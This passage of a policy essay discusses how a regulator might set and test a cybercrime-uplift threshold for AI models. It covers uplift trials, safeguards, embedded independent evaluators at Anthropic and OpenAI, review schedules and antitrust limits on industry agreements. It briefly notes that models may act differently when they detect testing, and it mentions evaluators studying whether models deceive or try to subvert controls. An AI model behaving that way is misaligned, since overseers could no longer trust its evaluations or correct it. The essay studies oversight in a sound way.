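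A developer would object that with tenfold uncertainty almost every capable model falls in the middle group, so the rule in effect demands safeguards from everyone and the arithmetic adds little. That is largely true today. However, the participants would have chosen this burden of proof openly, and the regulator could use the calculation to see which missing facts matter most. In this case, it would have seen that it should find out whether AI attracts new criminals before refining its estimate of the ransom. The method can't settle a close case, and a regulator that published "0.25" without its range would repeat what Ruckelshaus regretted in Tacoma, where uncertain risks turned into definite numbers in public discussion.

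### Turning the limit into a test result

The regulator can't watch criminals use a model before its release, so it needs something testers can measure in advance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three methods: automated tests of the model, attempts by experts to misuse it, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. The trials measure "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines, for safety research, as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI.

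The limit is too small to test directly in a trial. Telling a success rate of 2.25 per cent from one of 2 per cent would take about 52,000 simulated attacks in each group, by the usual statistical standards. Testers could study a single step instead. Suppose a successful attack requires the criminal to break in, spread through the network and disable the backups, with chances of 20, 25 and 40 per cent, which multiply to 2 per cent. If the model helps only with breaking in, the limit is reached when that step's chance rises from 20 to 22.5 per cent. Detecting that change would still take about 4,200 attempts per group.

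Real trials are much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological and similar dangers. In one, 57 novices were about four times as accurate at answering questions when they used AI. In another, 153 novices did laboratory work, and AI gave them no significant advantage on the main measure and only a modest benefit on intermediate steps. The tasks differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a high test score doesn't necessarily mean an equally large increase in real attacks.

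Experts therefore have to estimate the link between test scores and attacks, as they did for Murray and colleagues. Suppose the regulator's test consists of 40 simulated break-ins of increasing difficulty. For each score, the experts estimate how much a model with that score would add to criminals' chance of success. The middle estimate is the median of their answers, and the cautious estimate is a figure that only one expert in ten considers too low.

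| Tasks completed out of 40 | Added chance, middle estimate | Added chance, cautious estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.02 points | 0.08 points |
| 16 | 0.08 points | 0.25 points |
| 24 | 0.25 points | 0.8 points |
| 32 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

The limit of 0.25 points corresponds to 24 tasks in one column and 16 in the other. Choosing between them means deciding how much to fear a mistake, so the regulator takes the question back to the participants, who choose the cautious column. Better tools and instructions often let developers and users get more out of a model after its release, so the regulator also subtracts a safety margin of four tasks, which sets the capability threshold at 12 tasks out of 40. A developer whose model completes 12 or more may not release it until testers have confirmed that its safeguards keep the added chance below 0.25 points.

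The model in the example completes 32 tasks and so needs safeguards. These must remove at least half of the help it gives criminals on the middle estimate, and at least five-sixths on the cautious estimate. The developer could train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for signs of crime, or offer the strongest version only to verified security firms. Testers would have to attack the safeguards as criminals would. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by modifying a model whose weights anyone can download. Developers of downloadable models cannot enforce safeguards after release, so the threshold would in practice forbid them from publishing such a model. These developers and the researchers who depend on their models would have good reason to ask to take part in the discussion.

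Scores on public tests rise quickly, and a test that every new model completes can't serve as a threshold. Anthropic's Claude went from about 20 to 60 per cent on Cybench between two versions released in 2025. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of testing only the finished model. The regulator could replace the tasks regularly, keep some of them secret and look at how the model behaves in ordinary use, which would require people inside the company.

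### Who checks a secret result

In Alaska, the companies and the citizens' council could question the tanker analysis every month. The participants who set the hospital limit would struggle to check whether an AI model met it. A list of the break-ins the model had completed, and an account of how testers got past its safeguards, would be useful to criminals. Developers also want to keep their training methods from rivals.

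One remedy is for independent evaluators to work inside the company and report publicly. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, which explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff received access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

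OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither project is meant to measure how much a model helps criminals, so a cybercrime threshold would need a further agreement. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and the evaluators in the invented case should insist on the same right.

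The main argument for these arrangements is that outsiders miss too much if they see only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research points out that some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, and that others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Procedures also matter for cybercrime, where the safety of a release depends on how well the company's monitoring staff spot criminal accounts.

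Critics doubt that the access is deep enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx found that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the credible partners, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

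Gyges (2026) objects to the whole approach in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not one. He argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its access, and that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR because its staff have social ties to Anthropic's, which METR discloses. He wrote this a month before the two organisations announced their terms. The promise not to veto reports answers part of his complaint but not the point about revocation, since Anthropic could end the arrangement instead of vetoing a report.

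Redactions can also leave outsiders with little to check, as they did in METR's November report on Anthropic's research. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote on 4 December that the missing information was too sensitive to share. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

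The cybercrime threshold has an advantage here, because the participants could write their questions before seeing any results. They could ask whether the model completed 12 or more tasks, whether the safeguards keep the added chance below 0.25 points on the cautious estimate, and whether the answer would change if criminals made 100 attempts on hospitals a year instead of 50. Evaluators could answer each question publicly without naming any weakness. The regulator should choose and pay the evaluators with the participants' agreement, and a law should guarantee the evaluators' access so that the company cannot end it.

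With those changes, the remedy would be good enough when the result is clear. It would work less well if the evaluators disagreed among themselves about the evidence, as happened over Anthropic's threshold for AI research. A second team with the same access would help, though each additional person who knows how to defeat a safeguard makes a leak more likely.

### A limit that keeps up with the models

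METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Negotiated rules at EPA took almost three years on average. At METR's rate, time horizons would double ten times in three years, which is about a thousandfold increase.

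Time horizons don't measure criminals' success, and the trend may not last. But if the added chance of success also doubled every 3.6 months, a model family that added 0.06 today would pass the limit of 0.25 in about seven months. A process that started only when the danger became obvious would finish far too late.

The participants can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on the limit in advance and separating the parts that change at different speeds. How many deaths a society will accept in return for a useful technology probably won't change every quarter. The relation between test scores and real attacks might. The regulator could set its review dates accordingly:

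| What the regulator reviews | How often | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test tasks and the table linking scores to attacks | Every three months | Experts and evaluators |
| Number of attempts, losses and deaths | Every year | Analysts, with insurers, hospitals and police |
| The limits of $150 million and 0.25 deaths | Every two years | All the participants |

Certain events would trigger an early review, such as a death that investigators trace to an AI-assisted attack, or twice as many attempts as the regulator assumed. The schedule also needs a rule for missed dates. When EPA's second-stage drinking water rule came years late, the first-stage limits stayed in force, so the delay benefited anyone who preferred them. Here the threshold could fall by two tasks whenever the regulator missed a review of the test, which would give developers a reason to want the review. Campaigners who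 wanted a lower threshold might then try to delay it, so the regulator should cap the total reduction.

Fixed limits with fixed reviews allow a decision on each new model within weeks, because the developer need only take the test and, if necessary, demonstrate its safeguards. But the quarterly step may be too slow or too crude. Nine human experts needed weeks or months for one of Murray and colleagues' risk models. Simulated experts could update the table overnight, but in the one case where the researchers compared the two groups, the simulated experts estimated much less added risk, so relying on them would tend to delay warnings. A regulator could use them to tighten the threshold between reviews but require human experts before loosening it.

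The deeper objection is that new abilities raise new value questions. If the next model can run an entire attack without a human, the number of criminals may no longer limit the number of attempts, a case the original participants never discussed. Anthropic's question about steady progress that depended on AI was of this kind. A standing group of about a dozen participants, with the right to suspend a release for a few weeks while it consults the others, would deal with most such surprises. The group would not help if a model's abilities went unnoticed until after release, so the safety margin has to cover that possibility.

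### Rival developers and antitrust law

The participants also have to decide what to compare a model with. Suppose three companies sell models that give criminals the same help. Any one of these models would add 0.5 points compared with a world that had none. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals would switch to another, so each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing, although together the models cause 0.5 expected hospital deaths a year. Tacoma didn't have this problem, because it had only one smelter and closing it ended those emissions.

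The regulator can measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as what criminals could do on a chosen date before any of the three models existed. A newcomer could complain that this blames its model for a danger its rivals had already created. The complaint is fair unless the regulator applies the same threshold to models already on sale and makes their developers add safeguards or withdraw them. That would be expensive for the companies and unwelcome to their customers, but without it the threshold would mainly protect whoever released a model first. Criminals will use the most helpful model they can get, so one careless developer can undo the others' precautions.

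The companies could in principle agree on a common threshold, which would be quicker than waiting for a government to set one. In the United States, however, they would risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on limits to what they sell. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

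A good motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. But public statements in favour of caution are very different from a contract to delay products, and the subscribers may well lose. Companies could probably defend a shared test more easily than a shared promise not to release any model that completes 12 tasks, because a test leaves each company free to decide how to respond to the result. However, if each company sets its own threshold, the least careful company determines the risk.

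Amodei's waiver would let the companies agree on the threshold as well. It would also let the largest developers meet in private and settle on conditions that smaller rivals couldn't afford, with safety as the justification. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify which talks the government considers harmless, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The September suit came from customers, so guidance alone would not have prevented it.

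It is safer for a public authority to set the threshold. EPA's drinking water negotiation also brought competitors together, but it produced a federal rule that every supplier had to follow, even those that had not agreed to it. In the cybercrime example, developers would give evidence and argue about the limit, but the regulator would decide. Each company would show its confidential results only to the evaluators, so no company would learn a rival's plans. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would benefit them.

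This depends on a government willing to act, and the large companies could still try to shape the rule in their favour, as campaigners say they did with the EU's code. Open meetings and seats for smaller developers would make that harder. Until a government acts, a single company could adopt the threshold of 12 tasks, invite evaluators chosen by others to check it, and publish the result. It would not need its rivals to agree, but it would have to accept that some of the criminals it turned away would use a competitor's model.
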